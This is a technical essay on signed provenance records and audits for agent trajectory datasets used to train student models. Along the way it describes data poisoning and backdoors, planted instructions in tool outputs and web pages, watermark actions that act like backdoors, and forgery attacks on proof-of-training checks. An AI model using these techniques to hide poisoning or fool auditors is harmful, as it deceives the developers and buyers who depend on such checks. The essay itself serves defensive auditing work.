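Both methods can prove that a committed program ran with committed weights but, like a replay check, neither can show that the weights are free of backdoors. A hash of the weights still helps by connecting the dataset to a model that someone has tested. If a developer tests a closed teacher on ambiguous tasks and later collects 4,000 trajectories with the same weights hash, she knows the provider hasn't changed the weights in between. The provider could also fine-tune the teacher inside an enclave and sign a statement of which base model and data it used, though someone would still have to examine the data. Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 10% to 13% for training on eight confidential GPUs, so fine-tuning this way is feasible.

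An enclave can authenticate observations too. If the collection program runs inside the enclave and connects directly to a website, it can check the site's certificate and sign the page it received, much as TLSNotary does with a notary. With either method, a genuine page can still contain malicious instructions.

An enclave's owner can also switch it off, so a contractor could end any run he doesn't like and start it again, though encryption makes it harder for him to tell which runs those are. The program could make this harder still by using seeds the developer assigned in advance and keeping all 5,000 runs encrypted until the last one finishes. He could throw away the whole batch, but he would then have to pay for another 5,000 runs with the same seeds.

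## What should a signed record of a trajectory dataset contain, and how much auditing is enough?

An auditor can only use evidence that somebody saved. He needs the seeds to replay a run and the rejected runs to rebuild the filter's output. A developer who wants others to be able to check her dataset therefore has to decide what to record before she collects it.

Suppose a contractor uses an open teacher model to generate the customer-service runs for her, making ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. Her filter keeps 4,000 of the 5,000 runs, which she may later sell.

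### The record, field by field

The first part of the record is a plan. The contractor signs it, and the developer enters its hash in a public log before any run starts. The software that collects the runs fills in the rest of the record.

| Stage | Field | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Teacher | Hash of the weights, the base model and any fine-tuning; for a closed model, the provider and exact version name |
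| Plan | Prompts | The full system prompt and tool descriptions |
| Plan | Tasks | The 500 tasks and a number for each of the 5,000 attempts |
| Plan | Sampler | Temperature, cut-offs, inference program, GPU type, and the rule that turns a later public random number into 5,000 seeds |
| Plan | Environment | Hash of the container image, approved addresses, and the simulated customer's model, prompt and settings |
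| Plan | Filter | Hashes of its code and of the image it runs in |
| Each run | Messages | Every request as sent and every response as received, with the provider's signature if there is one |
| Each run | Observations | The raw output of every tool, plus the cleaned-up text if the teacher read that instead |
| Each run | Outcome | The database's final state, outgoing connections, and whether the filter kept the run or which rule rejected it |
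| Each run | Source | The machine and worker that produced it, and when |
| Whole set | Contents | One hash covering all 5,000 runs, the hash of the training file, and the number of runs kept, rejected and crashed |
| Whole set | Signatures | The contractor's and the developer's |

The hash of the weights is easy to get when the teacher is an open model. In INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar et al.), each volunteer's machine hashed the weights it had downloaded and compared the result with the training machines' hash before generating anything. If a closed model plays the customer, the contractor can record only the model name the API returned.

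A buyer needs to know which entries somebody measured and which somebody merely repeated. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes kBs-aibom, a tool that labels each entry in an AI system's inventory as declared, inferred or unresolved and points to the evidence. Those labels would suit this record too. Another label, for facts that the developer knows but won't publish, would have made NVIDIA's "Undisclosed" entries much less ambiguous.

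The collection software should hash each run as soon as it ends, on the machine that ran it. A reseller that handles the logs later can alter them, because it already has to process them for billing. It may drop steps, shorten records, paraphrase observations and rename tools, according to *TRACE* (2026). Agent software rarely guards against this. The systems surveyed in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) write to logs that the operator could edit, truncate or reorder, judging by their papers' descriptions.

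Some researchers instead hide a watermark in the agent's actions, which can survive when a signature is lost. *TrajMark* (2026) proposes one, but recommends signed logs wherever a trusted logger can attach signatures and later users keep them. *TRACE* describes ActHook, a watermark that plants secret actions in a dataset so that they reappear in any model trained on a stolen copy. This should worry buyers, because a student model trained on a legitimately purchased copy would presumably learn the actions too, and they work much like a backdoor. The seller should declare any such watermark in the record.

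### Checking one run without seeing the rest

The single hash covering all 5,000 runs can be the top of a hash tree. With only four runs $r_1$ to $r_4$, the contractor first hashes each run together with its number, $h_i = H(i, r_i)$. He then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left:

$$\text{root} = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\ H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

Suppose the buyer wants to check run 3. The contractor sends her $r_3$ and two hashes, $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. She calculates $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$, combines that with the other hash, and compares the result with the signed root. If the contractor had changed a single character of run 3, the roots would differ. She learns nothing readable about the other runs, which matters if they contain confidential material. (He should add a random number to each run before hashing it, or someone could confirm a guess about a short record.)

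The number of extra hashes grows slowly, because each level of the tree halves the number of values. For 5,000 runs the buyer needs 13 hashes, or 416 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The plan numbers all 5,000 attempts in advance so that the buyer can check that the contractor included every run, which the tree doesn't prove. If the buyer asks for run 2,317, the contractor has to produce a kept run, a rejected run or a crash report. Failing to produce any of these is as suspicious as a wrong hash.

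Rejected runs can also reveal problems in the accepted ones. Suppose the record shows that 780 of the 1,000 rejected runs failed the task, 20 crashed, and 200 contacted an unapproved address. None of those 200 is in the training file, but they suggest that a tool contains planted instructions or that the teacher model is prone to this behavior. The same problem may have affected the 4,000 accepted runs in ways the filter doesn't test for. If the seller delivers only the final file, the buyer can't see this evidence.

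Keeping a complete record conflicts with privacy, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* points out that selective disclosure can remove what a verifier would check. The tree helps a little because the seller can hide a run from the public and still show it to an auditor who asks for it by number.

### What existing formats leave out

A developer probably shouldn't invent a new format for this. Software companies already publish bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a product's components, and standards bodies have extended them to AI.

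CycloneDX is one of the two main formats for bills of materials. Version 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025 (Ecma International, *Standard ECMA-424*, 2025). An example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* lists a speech model's training data as a separate component, links the model to it, and names the model's ancestors. Version 1.7 also added citations, which can declare where each piece of information came from, according to FOSSA, a company that sells tools for making bills of materials.

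The other format, SPDX, has a profile for datasets. SPDX's *Dataset* requires, among other things, that every dataset have a stated licence. *TAIBOM* (2025) criticises SPDX for treating data as fixed external files and having no proper way to track their provenance, and CycloneDX's dataset format for being too flat to express how datasets relate to one another. Some of this may already be out of date, because the release candidate that Bennet presented in February (*What's new in SPDX 3.1*, 2026) revises the dataset profile and captures more about provenance.

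Governments have begun to recommend such lists. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidance on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials. These include a hash of the model, the list author's signature, and the model's lineage, such as models used for distillation, so a student model's list would name its teacher. For datasets, Digital Watch's *G7 working group advances cybersecurity approach for AI systems* lists provenance, content, statistical properties, sensitivity, licences and the tools used to make them. Allan Friedman, who used to lead the US government's work on bills of materials, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that many of the recommended groups of fields are hard to measure or even define across organisations.

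| Format | What it can already hold | What a trajectory record has to add |
|---|---|---|
| CycloneDX | Models, datasets, their links, ancestors, signed claims | Seeds, per-run prompts and observations, rejected runs |
| SPDX | Dataset description, licence, hashes, relationships | The same |
| OpenSSF model signing | Hashes of a model's files and a signature | Everything about how the files were made |
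| SLSA and in-toto | The process, its settings, inputs and outputs | An agreed list of fields for agent runs |

OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, has a model-signing format that would work equally well on a folder of trajectories. But the signature would show only who signed the folder and that nobody has changed it since.

CycloneDX lets a company add its own named properties. The sample record in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) stores a model's batch size, numerical precision and GPU type this way, in one line of text. A contractor could store the temperature and seeds the same way. But another contractor would choose different names, so no standard program could read the entries and start a replay.

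An in-toto statement is probably the best format for the record. Its subject would be the root of the hash tree, and its details would be the fields above. The student's CycloneDX or SPDX list can then point to it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating any of these documents as proof that a system is safe.

### Which evidence detects which attack

An auditor who has the record still has to choose a check that can detect the attack he is worried about. In this table, "signature" means the provider's signature on each response, and "replay" means running the teacher over the recorded text with the committed seeds.

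| Attack | Signature | Replay | Secure hardware | Second teacher | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relay swaps the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it hashes the weights | Unlikely | Sometimes |
| A relay alters a tool call | Yes | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Only with the trigger |
| A contractor secretly selects runs | No | Only with a fixed list of runs | Only with a fixed list of runs | Sometimes | Sometimes |
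| A genuine page contains planted text | No | No | No | Sometimes | Only with the trigger |
| Someone has manipulated the teacher's weights | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A signature won't reveal whether the provider itself made a swap, and replay requires the teacher's weights. The plan also needs a fixed list of attempts, as the entries for selection show.

The bottom two rows contain no "yes". In both cases the record is accurate, and the remaining evidence depends on another model behaving differently or on a tester choosing the right input. A developer whose main worry is planted text in product reviews would waste money on secure hardware, and restricting what the teacher can read would help her more.

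### How many trajectories to check

Some checks are practical to run on the whole dataset. Rerunning the filter on 5,000 runs takes minutes, and replaying all 4,000 trajectories would cost around $80 at Prime Intellect's rate. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes carefully reading each trajectory would need 667 hours to read all 4,000, so she has to read a sample.

If a fraction $f$ of the set is bad, and a reader always recognises a bad trajectory, the chance that $n$ random checks miss all of them is

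$$(1-f)^n$$

With 100 bad trajectories in 4,000, $f$ is 2.5%, and 200 checks miss them all 0.6% of the time. (Never drawing the same trajectory twice lowers this slightly, to about 0.55%.) To bring the chance down to 1%, she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{4.6}{f}$$

| Bad items | Size of the set | Chance that 200 checks miss them all | Checks needed for a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
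| 100 | 4,000 | 0.6% | 182 |
| 225 | 45,000 | 37% | about 920 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 61% | 1,840 |
| 100 | 400,000 | 95% | about 18,400 |

The second row uses the smallest dose that had any effect on WebArena. The other rows assume that 100 bad trajectories are enough to have an effect whatever the size of the dataset, as the near-constant thresholds suggest. Under that assumption, she always has to read about 4.6% of the data, which takes 30 hours for 4,000 trajectories and more than 3,000 hours for 400,000. Reviewing a fixed number of samples, such as 200, is therefore decent evidence for a small dataset but almost none for a large one.

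Readers can also miss bad trajectories that they check. If a reader recognises a bad trajectory with probability $d$, the chance of finding none becomes $(1-df)^n$. A reader who recognises half of them needs 367 checks instead of 182. If a trait leaves no visible sign, $d$ is zero, so reading more trajectories doesn't help.

Suppose an auditor reads 200 trajectories from a dataset of 4,000 and finds nothing wrong. By the $3/n$ rule, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% are bad, which still allows about 60. That is fewer than the 80 that barely worked on τ-bench, but more than the 40 that had no effect. She would have to read 459 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one bad trajectory if there were 40. That may not be enough if reinforcement learning follows, because it can amplify a backdoor that looked harmless.

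If she finds a bad trajectory, deleting it isn't enough, because one in a sample of 200 suggests about 20 in the whole set. There could be more, since a set with 95 would also produce one or none in such a sample about 5% of the time. She can use the source field to find every run from the same worker, machine and tool, and read those next.

The auditor's sample has to be unpredictable, and the contractor has to sign the root before she draws it. Otherwise he can prepare the runs he expects her to pick. An early scheme for checking training runs had a similar weakness, because the verifier repeated only the steps that changed the model's weights the most. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker could make those steps valid and fake the rest.

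### Connecting the dataset to the finished student

Someone who buys the trained student but not the data can't tell from the record whether it covers everything the student was trained on. The record may describe 4,000 clean trajectories when the developer also used 100 others. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), tests on the finished model can't dependably confirm or rule out that it saw a particular example, so the trainer should commit to the data before training.

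Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a method for settling this a proof of training data. In their version the trainer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier then does the following:

1. She checks that the trainer used the right starting weights and data order. Both come from a seed. To make it, the trainer hashes each data point, joins all those hashes and a number he picks end to end, and hashes the result. Changing one bit of one trajectory gives a completely different order, so the trainer can't design data afterward to fit a finished model.
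2. She checks that each checkpoint has memorised the data that came just before it. Models predict text they have just trained on unusually well, and the effect fades later. She compares the loss on those data with the loss on text the model never saw.
3. She repeats the training between any two checkpoints that look suspicious.

With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests in the first two steps used 1.3% as much compute as the original training. In experiments with GPT-2, they exposed several kinds of fake record, including one that joined two different training runs. But the memorisation test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know what to test. Repeating a stretch of training does reveal additions, if she picks the right stretch. Choi and colleagues say their method misses small additions and can't detect inserted backdoors, which are the main worry here.

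Repeating a step also has a weakness, because GPUs introduce small rounding differences and the verifier has to accept a result that is only close. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker invents a series of tiny random steps from a fresh model to the finished one, then declares a learning rate so low that real training would hardly move the weights. Each invented step is then within the tolerance, whatever data the attacker names. A dishonest trainer could use the same trick to attach a clean dataset to a poisoned student. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) observes that a successful forgery can imply that a model both was and wasn't trained on the same examples.

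Verifiers can reject absurd learning rates, and Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that is smaller for smaller steps. This tolerance stopped the attacks known at the time, but they couldn't prove that it would stop new ones. Chang and colleagues' scheme is designed for disputes over who owns a model. It doesn't examine the real training data, so a buyer couldn't use it to find out what those data were.

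*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) introduced what seems to be the most practical method so far. The software records every training step in a signed chain, with a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It replays a random 1% of the steps while training continues. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The method detected undeclared additions that a statistical method missed, and almost always caught spread-out poisoning of a size known to work.

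Those were pretraining experiments, and fine-tuning takes far fewer steps. Training on 4,000 trajectories three times, 16 at a time, takes 750 steps. If the trainer slips in 100 poisoned trajectories, one in each of 100 steps, an auditor who replays 1% of the steps will miss all of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. If the trainer packs them into seven steps, that probability rises to 93%. Replaying half the steps would cut it to 0.8%. This takes about half as much compute as the training, which is manageable for a small fine-tuning run.

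The scheme also depends on a program that runs on the trainer's own computer and signs the chain. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption is probably the weakest part of the design, because a determined trainer has plenty of time to study the program.

Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't need such a program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask, for instance, whether the agent contacts an unapproved address in any trajectory, and get a provably correct answer without seeing the data. But the proofs are slow to generate. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a 10-million-parameter model, and the 7B student is 700 times larger.

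Reinforcement learning complicates this because the student generates its own data during training. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover it, since data can't be hashed before they exist. Liu and Sharma's software hashes each batch when it is used in training, so it could in principle cover reinforcement learning, although they haven't tested that. The student's runs would need the same kind of record as the teacher's, with seeds, observations and rejected attempts.
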